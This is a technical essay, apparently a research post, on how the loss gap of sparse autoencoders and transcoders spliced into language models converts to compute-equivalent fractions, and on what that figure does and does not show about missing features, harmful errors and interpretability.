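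None of these scores come from strengths chosen to cause damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues optimised the strengths of the unnecessary subcomponents to cause damage, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such attacks would be undesirable, because a precise enough attack can add up some of the harmless noise in a model. They did not convert these results into compute.

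### Why Goodfire's scores and the GPT-4 figure are not comparable

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their figures of 8% to 27% with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, the only other published figure they knew of. They consider the comparison favourable to their method because their method replaces the whole model, not just one layer. They caution in a footnote that the comparison assumes the two models were about equally close to compute-optimal training.

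That assumption probably makes a large difference. The Goodfire model trained on about 780 tokens per parameter, far beyond the 20 used for Chinchilla. Like the 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section, it therefore scores lower on its own training curve than on the compute-optimal frontier. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives an idea of the size of the effect. For 67 million parameters and 52 billion tokens, it puts the penalty for the model's size at 0.91 nats and the penalty for limited data at 0.25 nats. With the size fixed, a gap of 0.23 nats gives

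F = (0.25 / 0.48)^(1/0.366) = 17%

On the compute-optimal frontier, the same gap gives

F = (1.16 / 1.39)^(1/0.178) = 36%

The measured score for this gap was 11.8%. The formula overestimates the unmodified model's loss by about 0.27 nats, presumably because the text is different, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate. But the calculation suggests that the choice of curve alone could double the score.

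The learning rate schedule has the opposite effect and raises the scores in the table. Bushnaq and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak, so the early checkpoints were saved before it had finished falling. The net effect on the comparison with the GPT-4 figure cannot be determined, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, its number of training tokens or the reference curve.

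The methods also had different training objectives. OpenAI's autoencoder was trained to reconstruct activations, which doesn't directly optimize for preserving the model's predictions. Goodfire's decomposition was trained to keep the model's output the same, which is much closer to what the score measures. But replacing 24 matrices gives errors many more chances to build up than replacing one vector. A fair test would be to train a TopK autoencoder on Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model and score it on the same training curve. Goodfire has released the model and its training logs, so this would take fairly little work.

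### Transcoders on the same model

The Goodfire paper compares its method with transcoders on this model but reports only the increase in loss. Some transcoders predict the output of one MLP layer, while others read from one layer and write to several. When all four MLP layers were replaced at once, the decomposition at first appeared to perform better because it increased loss less for the same number of active parts.

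This was partly because the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output, while the decomposition was trained to match the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore retrained the transcoders on the model's output. The best retrained transcoders then outperformed the decomposition in some tests, but only under the conditions they were trained in.

Because the target model is the same, the loss and compute columns in the table above can serve as points on its training curve. Interpolating between them gives a rough compute equivalent for each transcoder result. The next table lists these estimates for the transcoders that predict a single layer.

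| Test | Loss increase | Approximate compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One layer replaced, average over layers; trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 16–27% |
| Four layers replaced, each given the original model's activations; trained the same way | 0.18 at best | 18% |
| Four layers replaced, with errors passed on; trained the same way | 0.32 at best | just under 8% |
| Four layers replaced; trained one layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 | well under 8% |

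The second test is easier than it sounds, because the original model has to run alongside to give each transcoder correct inputs. Transcoders trained on correct inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 nats once errors could pass from one layer to the next. Those trained with errors present also did badly when given correct inputs, adding 1.6 to 2.2 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with errors present learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each layer does.

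The decomposition was much steadier, adding 0.32 to 0.42 nats in all three settings, which would be a score of 8% or less. This is worse than the 0.23 nats in the earlier table, even though the same rule for keeping subcomponents applied to the attention layers there as well. The two evaluations may therefore differ in some other way, and small differences between the converted scores mean little. The transcoders' drop is too large to explain this way. They recover 16% to 27% of the compute when they replace one layer at a time, but well under 8% when they replace all four of the model's layers together.

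## Why the loss rises: missing information and harmful errors

An autoencoder can raise the loss by omitting information or by distorting information that is still present in its reconstruction. In some open models, researchers have closed up to half of the loss gap without adding latents. The GPT-4 figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary captured what GPT-4 learned in the first tenth of its training and lacks the features learned with the other 90% of the compute. A bigger dictionary may not be the only way to reduce the loss.

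### Two ways to raise the loss

Two hypothetical autoencoders show the difference between missing information and harmful errors. The first reconstructs everything except a direction that represents whether the text is in French, where it always outputs the average. Later layers can then only infer whether the text is in French from other clues. The second adds the same fixed vector to every activation. This removes no information, since subtracting the vector would restore the activation exactly. But the later layers were not trained on activations with that vector added, so they may predict much worse.

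Both autoencoders could have a compute-equivalent fraction of 10%, but only the one that doesn't encode French lacks a feature. In an intermediate case, an autoencoder has a latent for French, but it is often inactive on French tokens because only k latents can be active at once. The information is then missing on those tokens even though the dictionary contains the feature. A larger k would help, but a larger dictionary might not.

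The loss gap also depends on how much the layers after the autoencoder amplify an error of a given size. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured reconstruction quality and this amplification separately in Llama-3-8B. Autoencoders at later layers reconstructed activations better, and their errors were amplified less. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer mattered much less. If an autoencoder at one layer has a better compute figure than one at another layer, that is therefore only weak evidence that it found more of the features.

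### Random errors of the same size

In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared reconstruction errors with random errors, using Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 small and two million tokens of text. For each activation x with reconstruction x̂, Gurnee replaced x with a random point at the same distance from x as x̂ and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The reconstructions raised the loss and the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For autoencoders on attention outputs, the ratio for KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7.

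Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The reconstructions were shorter vectors than the originals, but shortening the originals to match had almost no effect. An autoencoder can also make similar errors on many tokens, and these might build up more than random errors, which differ from token to token. But when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much KL divergence at that token as a random error did. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random error, and others were far more harmful.

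This is limited evidence of harmful errors because random directions are a weak baseline. Gurnee gave the example of a model that uses only 500 of its 1,000 activation dimensions. Half of a random error's squared length would then fall in dimensions that have no effect. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so an error confined to the 500 useful dimensions would raise it about twice as much as a random error of the same length. That alone would explain the bottom of Gurnee's range. Missing a feature also causes an error along a direction the model uses, so an autoencoder that only missed features should still do worse than random.

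Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic baselines. One moved the activation along the difference between two unrelated real activations. Another moved it along the difference between two random vectors drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. An earlier interim report, *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (2024), had tried to improve the baseline by moving each activation towards a different one. Lee and Heimersheim found that baseline unfair because it also subtracts part of the original activation, which itself does damage.

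Much of the excess disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, reconstructions with various numbers of active latents caused nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched vectors. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

The errors in GPT-2 small therefore seem about as harmful as their size and the shape of the activations would predict, but this doesn't show what the errors consist of. The difference between two unrelated activations adds the features of one and subtracts those of the other, so an autoencoder whose errors do as much damage as that difference could be leaving out real features, adding false ones, or both.

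Some evidence suggests that sums of latents differ from real activations in ways that affect later layers. Real activations usually sit on a plateau, meaning that small changes to them have little effect on the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from latents and found no such plateaus around them, even after copying some statistical and geometric properties of real ones. A reconstruction may behave more like a real activation than these do, because the encoder picks its latents to fit one. If it does lose some of the plateau, small errors would do more damage to the output than they would around the original activation.

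### Linear and nonlinear error

Another approach is to examine the error itself, e = x − x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original activation, and split the error in two:

e = Bx + N

They call Bx the linear error and the remainder N the nonlinear error. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction d (a vector of length 1), the error should include the part of x that lies along d, which is (d · x) d. This is a linear function of x, so features missing from the dictionary should mostly end up in the linear error.

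Rearranging the equation gives

x̂ = (x − Bx) − N

The fit makes the disturbance N uncorrelated with the activation x, so no linear function of x can predict N. The reconstruction is therefore the sum of N and a linear transformation of x that weakens directions missing from the dictionary.

Engels and colleagues applied the split to publicly released autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The researchers left out the first 200 tokens of each context, which avoids the first-token problem, but tokens with massive activations can also distort averages. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all the reconstruction error in some layers of Qwen3-8B.

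In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with the number of active latents held fixed, a bigger dictionary reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error. One plausible reason is that a latent often switches off when its feature is weak, so the feature is missing from some reconstructions even though it is in the dictionary. This makes the resulting error a nonlinear function of x.

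To look for unlearned features, the team trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B autoencoder. The original autoencoder was at layer 20 and had about 16,000 latents, with 60 active per token. The two parts of its error were roughly equal in size. Training on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and produced latents that scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear error probably contains some unlearned features, though fewer than the linear error.

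Engels and colleagues then measured how much each part adds to the loss. For a range of autoencoders at the same layer, they spliced in the reconstruction with either the linear part, Bx, or the nonlinear part, N, added back. Each part closed a share of the loss gap roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part may have closed slightly more. If an autoencoder's two parts were equal in size, about half of the gap would come from nonlinear error, which a larger dictionary barely reduces.

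A better choice of latents doesn't remove the nonlinear error either. The team replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents for each activation, keeping the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

These results are consistent with Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 autoencoders, in which most of the error at 16 million latents doesn't depend on dictionary size.

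### When the reconstruction beats the original

Leaving information out can also lower the loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder on several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at once. For each token, they used gradients to pick the layer with the most influence on the prediction, and spliced in the reconstruction only at that layer. With 64 active latents, this lowered the loss by 0.20 nats relative to the unmodified model. An ordinary TopK autoencoder at layer 11 raised it by 0.10 nats.

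The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was still more than four times as high as with the ordinary autoencoder. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to match those predictions, the KL divergence fell by about 80% and the loss rose to 0.07 nats above the original model's loss.

They also added parts of the error back to the reconstruction. The part along the gradient of the prediction lowered the loss by a further 0.11 nats, so the autoencoder had discarded some useful information. The part at right angles to the gradient raised the loss by 0.33 nats. A loss gap is therefore a net result, so useful information can be missing even when the gap is zero or negative.

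The loss fell just as much when the team chose the layer using the model's own top prediction instead of the correct next token, which the method normally uses, so the drop did not depend on knowing the correct token. However, the test applied a chat model to ordinary web text, which may have left more room for improvement than usual. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a drop of 0.20 nats from this model's loss of about 4 nats would give a compute-equivalent fraction of about 170%. Because it exceeds 100%, this fraction can't be the share of the model's features that the autoencoder found.

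### Repairing the gap without new latents

If later layers mishandle information that is still in the reconstruction, a small adjustment to those layers should recover some of the loss. Chen and colleagues made such adjustments with low-rank adaptation, which changes a layer's output from Wx to

Wx + ABx

where W is the original weight matrix and A and B are narrow matrices (this B has nothing to do with the one above). Only A and B change during training. The training objective was to make the predictions with the autoencoder in place match those of the original model.

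Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and the others used different layers or the 9B and 27B models. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and stayed frozen, and the adapted layers all came after the autoencoder. After training on 15 million tokens from the Pile, the adapters closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap on held-out text. They were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have closed more of the gap.

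This is the clearest evidence against attributing the whole gap to missing information. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so any loss they recover must come from information it still contains. Features could still be missing in the ordinary sense, and the adapted layers might infer some of them from related latents or other tokens, just as a model could work out again that a text is in French.

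It is unclear how much of the repair works this way, but much of it seems to be simple. An adapter on only the first layer after the autoencoder achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. The repair increased the loss on 37% of tokens, and most of the benefit came from small improvements on many others.

Chen and colleagues lowered the loss even more when they adapted Llama-3.1-8B with several autoencoders in place. Adaptation reduced it from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three autoencoders and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. These results are harder to interpret because some of the adapted layers come before an autoencoder. Those layers can learn to produce activations that the next autoencoder reconstructs more easily, which could put more information into the latents.

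It is also possible to repair the autoencoder and leave the language model alone. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, first trained autoencoders on squared error as usual, then fine-tuned them briefly on a combination of squared error and KL divergence:

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL divergence)

Karvonen reset α for every batch to give the two terms equal weight. Fine-tuning on 25 million tokens closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap left by ordinary training. The tests covered Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and most comparisons between repairs used layer 12 of the Gemma model. Fine-tuning did not change the dictionary size or, in the TopK autoencoders, k.

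Fine-tuning can change which latents are active, so some of the improvement may come from extra information in the reconstruction. But Karvonen also tried much more limited repairs on a TopK autoencoder with 65,000 latents, 80 active at a time. A fixed low-rank linear map cannot add information to the reconstruction, yet applying one gave about 60% of the benefit of full fine-tuning. A rank-2 update to the autoencoder's weights gave more than half of the benefit. Such an update can shift the directions of all the latents only within a single plane, so it has little capacity to learn new concepts.

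Applying the linear map after fine-tuning the autoencoder barely improved the loss further, and Karvonen found the same pattern when combining other repairs. The methods seem to correct much the same error, so it would be wrong to add Karvonen's gain of 20% to 50% to the 30% to 55% from adapting the language model.

### Converting a repair into compute

Let F be the compute-equivalent fraction before a repair and c the share of the loss gap that the repair closes. The conversion formula then gives a new fraction of

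F_new = (1 + (1 − c)(F^(−g) − 1))^(−1/g)

The reducible loss cancels, so the calculation works even for GPT-4, whose losses are unpublished. The table uses g = 0.154, the exponent from the rounded Chinchilla constants.

| Share of the gap closed | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 15% | 57% |
| 30% | 3% | 18% | 61% |
| 50% | 7% | 29% | 70% |
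| 55% | 8% | 32% | 73% |

If low-rank adaptation worked as well on GPT-4 as on the Gemma models, the 10% figure would rise to between 18% and 32% without adding latents. Karvonen's fine-tuning would raise it to between 15% and 29%. The exponent g hardly affects these estimates. For any g from 0.05 to 0.178, closing 30% of the gap gives 18% or 19%, and closing 55% gives 32% to 34%. The main uncertainty is whether these methods would work equally well on a much larger model and a dictionary of 16 million latents. Chen and colleagues closed a larger share of the gap on larger models, but their largest had 27 billion parameters.

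The compute-equivalent figure can double or triple without any new latents, so it is a poor measure of how many features remain to be found. The lost compute also can't simply be divided between missing information and harmful errors. Starting from 10%, closing half of the loss gap gains 19 percentage points, and closing the other half gains the remaining 71. If each cause accounted for half of the gap in nats, whichever one we removed last would appear to account for most of the lost compute. It is better to state each cause's share in nats and convert only the total to compute.

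### Which model the repaired figure describes

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder to explain a particular model, but adapting the language model makes its later layers slightly different from the original's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable for some uses. They argue that, because they train the adapters to match the original model's predictions, a model with an autoencoder spliced in is closer to the original with the adapters than without them. They also checked the activations after the autoencoder on 500,000 tokens and found them slightly closer to the original model's than before adaptation. This makes it less likely that the adapted model reaches similar predictions through different internal computations.

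That is a reasonable defence of the adapted model as a substitute for the original, but it doesn't show that the original model's later layers can use the reconstruction without adaptation. The loss gap before adaptation tests that directly, while the gap after adaptation better indicates how much predictive information the latents carry. A paper that reports a compute figure after adaptation should therefore also report the figure before it, and say whether any adapted layers come before the autoencoder. If they do, the latents describe activations that the original model never produced.

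Fine-tuning the autoencoder avoids this problem, which is partly why Karvonen prefers it. But it also makes the loss gap a less independent test, because fine-tuning optimises something very close to it. On SAEBench, the fine-tuned autoencoders improved on some measures and got worse on others. Autoencoders that Karvonen trained on KL divergence and squared error from the start had similar losses to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several measures. One of these was how cleanly their latents separate related facts, such as a city's location and its language.

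## What equal loss does and does not show

The loss alone does not show that a spliced model with a compute-equivalent fraction of 10% behaves like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, or that the autoencoder explains a tenth of the original model. It also does not show that the latents are useless when the fraction is low, or that they explain the model well when it is high.

### Same loss, different behaviour

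Suppose two damaged versions of a model both have a loss of 2.1 nats, up from 2.0. The first is 0.1 nats worse on every token, so the probability of each correct token falls by 9.5% and its top choice rarely changes. The second is unchanged on 99% of tokens and 10 nats worse on the remaining 1%, where the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 22,000. If those tokens are scattered at random, a 100-token passage has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The second version would do much worse on a programming problem, where one wrong token can ruin the answer.

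Real autoencoders may partly show this second pattern. In the discussion of Bloom's autoencoders, one participant recalled that in an earlier test on one layer of GPT-2 small, most of the text had about the same loss with the autoencoder in place, but a very long tail of examples had much higher loss.

Smaller models also have more extra loss on some tokens than on others, so it matters whether they do worse on the same tokens as the spliced model. Testing this on the Pythia models would take little compute. With its autoencoder in place, Pythia-6.9B has almost the same loss as the untouched Pythia-1.4B on the same passages (3.205 and 3.190 nats). One could subtract the untouched Pythia-6.9B's loss from both, token by token, and measure how strongly the two sets of differences correlate. A weak correlation would mean that the extra loss is distributed differently across tokens in the two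 models, even though their averages are nearly equal.

Even a strong correlation would miss some differences between the models' predictions, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Two models can assign that token the same probability while assigning different probabilities to all the others. The KL divergence between them would detect this, although some of the difference may be noise that doesn't need explaining.

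For ordinary models, loss is a good guide to performance on tasks. Du (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss do about equally well on tasks if they share training data, tokenizer and architecture. On some tasks, performance stays at the level of random guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, which is the same for all of these tasks. On others, performance improves from the start. This threshold remained when the scoring gave partial credit, so it is not just a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

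The same relation may not hold for spliced models, so their loss may not predict which abilities survive. Nearly all of a spliced model's weights come from the larger model, so it may keep knowledge that no smaller model has while failing at something every smaller model can do.

Evidence on spliced models is thin. Chen and colleagues found that their adapters, which lower the spliced loss, also improved performance on a varied set of tasks, so loss and task performance at least tend to improve together. In a stress test of autoencoders trained on 128-token passages of OpenWebText, the loss stayed quite low on similar text, at later layers even up to about 200 tokens. But it rose substantially on Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and on the Children's Book Test, where it predicts a missing word in a story. A compute figure from web text would therefore have been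 too optimistic for these two tests.

Bushnaq estimated that most autoencoders reduce a model to the equivalent of one trained with 1% to 10% of its compute. In the 2024 discussion of this estimate, one participant suggested checking which subjects' scores fall most on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields. Another agreed that far too little work of this kind had been done, and thought that anyone who trains an autoencoder should also spend some time talking to the damaged model to find out in what ways it is worse.

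Tests on specific tasks could also favour the autoencoder. A separate online discussion concerned an estimate that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text reduces it to the level of GPT-3.5. The baseline for the 98% was a model that uses only the frequencies of tokens or token pairs. One participant pointed out that a single task could be enough to show that an explanation captures something GPT-3.5 lacks. If GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on the task, an explanation that preserves 80% of GPT-4's performance must capture something more, whatever its loss on web text. The same person expected this to be hard, because performance on such tasks is fragile and preserving 80% of it is much harder than recovering 80% of the loss.

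### A tenth of the compute is not a tenth of the features

The 10% would also be the share of GPT-4's features in its autoencoder only under some strong assumptions. Suppose the number of features that a model learns grows as C^b, where C is its training compute. A model trained with a fraction F of the compute then has

F^b

times as many features. At F = 10%, this is 10% if b = 1, but 32% if b = 0.5 and 56% if b = 0.25. The value of b for real models is unknown. More compute also goes into learning the same features more accurately, so b could easily be below 1.

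This calculation assumes that the autoencoder misses exactly the features that the smaller model never learned, which are presumably the least useful ones. Suppose instead that it misses features at random. Let a model that knows only token frequencies have a loss of 7 nats, let the target model's features together bring this down to 2, and let their contributions simply add up. Missing a random 1.9% of the features then adds about

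0.019 × (7 − 2) = 0.095 nats

On the refitted Chinchilla curve, that gap at a loss of 2 nats gives a compute-equivalent fraction of about 10%, even though the autoencoder has found 98% of the features.

Loss recovered would also be 98% in this example if we used the token-frequency model as the baseline. Loss recovered equals the share of features the autoencoder finds if it misses features at random and their effects on loss add up. The compute-equivalent fraction equals that share if the autoencoder misses only the least useful features and the number of features grows in proportion to compute. Real autoencoders probably satisfy neither set of assumptions, and some of their loss comes from harmful errors rather than missing features.

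The fraction of compute is an even worse measure of how much of the model's circuitry the autoencoder explains. In a spliced model, the original layers still do all the other computation, and the autoencoder describes only the vector passed between two of them. Someone could have autoencoders with perfect scores at every layer and still not know how the latents at one layer produce those at the next.

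Abilities don't shrink in proportion to compute either. Suppose training an ordinary model with a tenth of the compute raises its loss from 2.0 to 2.09 nats, and a task has a threshold of 2.05 nats, like those that Du found. The model with a loss of 2.0 can do the task to some extent, but the one with a loss of 2.09 performs at chance. On a task where performance improves gradually as loss falls, the two models might be hard to tell apart.

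### Do useful latents need a competitive loss?

The reader who compared Bloom's autoencoders with the Pythia models in February 2024 was worried about more than the size of the number, and the replies included a question about whether the rise in loss was a decisive problem for the whole research direction. The argument that followed is still the clearest statement of both positions.

The person who replied argued that comparing the spliced model with smaller models makes sense if people want autoencoders to provide a substitute model that competes across all kinds of text. Explaining a narrow task, monitoring or steering a model, and detecting lies don't require such a substitute. To monitor for a concept, for instance, one needs a latent that is active when the concept is present, even if the other latents can't rebuild the activation well. The same person expressed some pessimism about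 steering.

The critic answered that narrow success is too easy. For any single activation a and the output y that the network computes from it, the matrix

y aᵀ / ‖a‖²

turns a into y exactly. One could call a "the feature" and the matrix "the circuit", and the resulting explanation would be perfect on that input and nonsense on the next. Nobody trains autoencoders on single tokens, but the critic suspected that a milder form of the problem persists on any narrow set of text.

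The critic then argued that a network has a finite description length, so it can't contain a separate algorithm for each of a million small tasks and must reuse a smaller set of general ones. This should be truer of more capable models. If an autoencoder needs different features and circuits for different tasks, and these don't combine into a good reconstruction across all text, its latents are probably not the variables that the network computes with. Predictions based on them could then fail on new prompts. The critic was most concerned about predicting deception, which might depend on whatever machinery lets the network do well across many domains. On this view, a competitive loss is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the latents.

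The other side disputed both steps. They found it very plausible that frontier models owe their abilities to a huge number of crude heuristics. As evidence, they noted that language models rarely go through the sudden transitions seen in small experimental networks when they learn a general solution. They conceded that current models may be limited in important ways and that the question is very hard to settle.

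They said that real narrow explanations often generalise. An earlier analysis of how GPT-2 small works out which of two people received something had held up fairly well on examples designed to break it. Later work on the same task found interpretable latents for it both in autoencoders trained on general text and in those trained only on examples of the task.

The argument from description length seems weak to me as stated, because a model with billions of parameters has room for many heuristics. But the critic's warning about narrow reconstruction is sound and doesn't depend on that argument.

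A low compute figure also doesn't show that the latents are wrong. An autoencoder's latents can be correct and the loss can still rise a lot, because the autoencoder is missing others or because later layers amplify its reconstruction errors.

This matters less when one can test the intended use directly. To check whether a latent detects requests for medical advice, one can collect such requests, measure how often the latent is active on them, and ignore the spliced loss. Nobody has a comparable set of labelled examples of a future model's deception, so one has to trust that the latent tracks the variable the model uses, and poor reconstruction is a reason to doubt that it does.

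In a small experiment from the same discussion, a participant kept only the most active latents in a reconstruction and watched an attention head in the next layer. The top three latents were enough for the head to attend to "Mary" and not "John", but it took more when "Martha" replaced "John". A reconstruction that is good enough for an easy version of a task may therefore fail on a subtler one, and the weakly active latents may matter mainly in such cases.

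Bloom, who had worked in computational biology, used DNA sequencing to make both points. A sequencer that gets one or two letters of a gene wrong may be very accurate, yet bacteria given the resulting gene could die, so it isn't surprising when a small error does large damage. But someone who can never put a sequence back into a living cell can't be sure that the sequencer works. As a remedy, also taken from biology, Bloom suggested training many autoencoders on the same model and checking that they give similar results.

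The GPT-4 work gives some evidence that autoencoders with a modest compute figure can have useful latents. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, covering properties such as sentiment and language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answers in each task. On several GPT-4 autoencoders, the best latents beat the best single entries of the residual stream, and they improved during training although the training objective did not reward this. However, single entries are a weak baseline, and a classifier that used the whole residual stream would be harder to beat.

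*SAEBench* tested the relation between fidelity and usefulness more systematically, comparing more than 200 autoencoders of eight designs on eight measures, including how well their latents separate related concepts and how well they help remove knowledge from a model. Autoencoders that scored better on the usual proxies, such as loss recovered at a given sparsity, did not reliably score better on practical measures. The clearest example was Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without using the larger ones. They did slightly worse than other designs on the proxies but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with size.

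This counts against ranking autoencoders by their compute figures, since converting loss to compute doesn't change their order. It is weaker evidence about the 2024 dispute. The designs differed only slightly in fidelity, so the comparison can't show whether an autoencoder with a compute fraction of 90% would be far more useful than one with 10%.

Sparse autoencoders can also do poorly on tasks that don't require a low spliced loss. On a benchmark of steering and concept detection, they did worse at both than difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. We can't tell from this result whether a lower spliced loss would have helped.

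Some newer autoencoders have no spliced loss. In June 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described an autoencoder for activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Its output can't replace the original activations because each token needs its own vector. The researchers instead evaluated its usefulness for auditing, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Given a set of latents, the judge picked the right turn out of ten candidates 74% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary per-token autoencoder. But it preferred the averaged latents as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. For someone reading thousands of conversations, a complete description may matter more than identifying the exact turn.

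### Perfect reconstructions that explain nothing

A high compute figure is just as hard to interpret without knowing how the autoencoder achieved it. The simplest way to reach 100% is to copy the activations. Give the autoencoder two latents for each entry of x, one for positive values and one for negative:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, this takes 1,536 latents, at most 768 of them active. The loss gap is zero, but we have learned nothing, because the latents are just the numbers we started with. The same method works after any rotation of the activations, so infinitely many dictionaries of this kind give perfect reconstruction, and we can't use the loss to choose between them.

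Copying fails as an explanation because it isn't sparse. The online text *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparsity also makes autoencoders lossy, and that faithful reconstruction is basically achievable without it. A compute figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing k. Gao and colleagues found problems well before sparsity disappeared. At k = 512 in GPT-2 small, many latents were active on a large share of tokens, they detected known features less well, and their effects on the output were less sparse.

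Sparsity alone does not guarantee interpretability either. A footnote in the same paper describes a hypothetical autoencoder that is infinitely wide and has k = 1. It has a latent for every possible direction, so it can reconstruct any activation with a single latent. This autoencoder is as sparse as possible and has a compute-equivalent fraction of 100%, but it only lists all the vectors that could occur, without any structure that would help anyone understand them.

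No real dictionary comes close to this limit. If activations could point in any direction in 768 dimensions, a dictionary would need more than 10^383 latents to keep the squared error below 10% using one latent per activation. Real activations are far less spread out. A dictionary could also memorise the activations in its training data, but testing on held-out text would reveal that.

A weaker form of the problem affects dictionaries of ordinary size. Picking one latent out of 25,000 conveys about 15 bits of information, compared with about 24 for one out of 16 million. Each active latent in the larger dictionary can therefore describe the activation more precisely, whether or not it represents anything a person would recognise. Gao and colleagues make this point about squared error, and it applies equally to the spliced loss. When a wider dictionary improves the compute figure at the same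 k, part of the improvement may come from this extra precision.

A dictionary can be sparse, easy to understand and perfect at reconstruction, yet only restate the model's input. Before the first layer of GPT-2, the residual stream is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 50,257 tokens and one for each of the 1,024 positions therefore reconstructs it exactly, with two latents active at a time.

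### Measuring the loss with explained latents

One commenter in the discussion of Bushnaq's estimate supported measuring the loss in compute but wanted a second measure for explainability, based on whether people can state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a latent to be active. Gao and colleagues had already tried to combine the two. Their test replaces each latent's true value with a value predicted from an explanation of that latent, then measures the language model's loss with the resulting reconstruction spliced in. This loss measures how well the model performs when it receives only the part of the activation that the explanations account for.

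They generated the explanations automatically using a version of Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a latent with short patterns of tokens.

1. Take up to 16 random examples on which the latent is active.
2. Shorten each example from the left as far as possible while the latent keeps at least half of its original strength.
3. Replace each remaining token with padding. If the latent stays active, that position becomes a wildcard.
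4. Add padding at the start to find out whether the latent depends on absolute position.
5. Combine the patterns. On new text, a match with one of them gives a simulated value s for the latent.

The simulated value still needs the right scale. If a is the latent's true value, the multiplier that minimises the squared error between them is

c = E[s a] / E[s²]

where E is the average over a training set of tokens. The decoder then turns the scaled values c s into a reconstruction, which goes into the language model as usual.

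This penalises explanations that are too broad, which many other tests do not. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts activity on every "stop" has perfect recall because it catches every true case, but its precision is poor if most of its predictions are wrong. EleutherAI, an open research group, notes the same bias towards broad explanations in simulation scoring, where a language model predicts the latent's activity on each token and the score is the correlation with the real values.

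Suppose a and s are each either 0 or 1, and the explanation is right only one time in twenty when it predicts that the latent is active. The formula then gives c = 0.05, which equals the precision. For every twenty such predictions, the explained latent contributes a twentieth of its proper value on the one correct token and adds a little noise on the other nineteen. The effect on the language model is almost the same as removing the latent. Missed activations also raise the loss, more so for latents that are active often.

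On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, explanations of this kind accounted for more of the model's performance than bigrams, a weak baseline that predicts each token from the previous one alone. Gao and colleagues did not convert the result into compute, but it would almost certainly equal a far smaller fraction of the model's pretraining compute than the autoencoder gets with its true latent values. Individual explanations ranged from good to nearly worthless. One example has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

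A larger k lowers the spliced loss with true latent values, but with simulated values the loss was lower for smaller k. Wider dictionaries lowered the loss in both cases. Choosing k by the ordinary compute figure would therefore favour latents that are harder to explain, at least with this method.

Token patterns can express only a very limited range of explanations, so a high loss in this test may reflect poor explanations rather than poor latents. A latent for sarcasm could be coherent even if no short token pattern predicts it. English explanations could describe such a latent, but a language model would have to simulate every latent on every token, and Gao and colleagues considered even measuring precision this way extremely expensive with GPT-4. Running a model of the same ability now costs much less, so the test is more practical. EleutherAI's cheaper method, which asks a model whether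 a whole passage contains the feature, can't replace simulation here because it gives no value for individual tokens.

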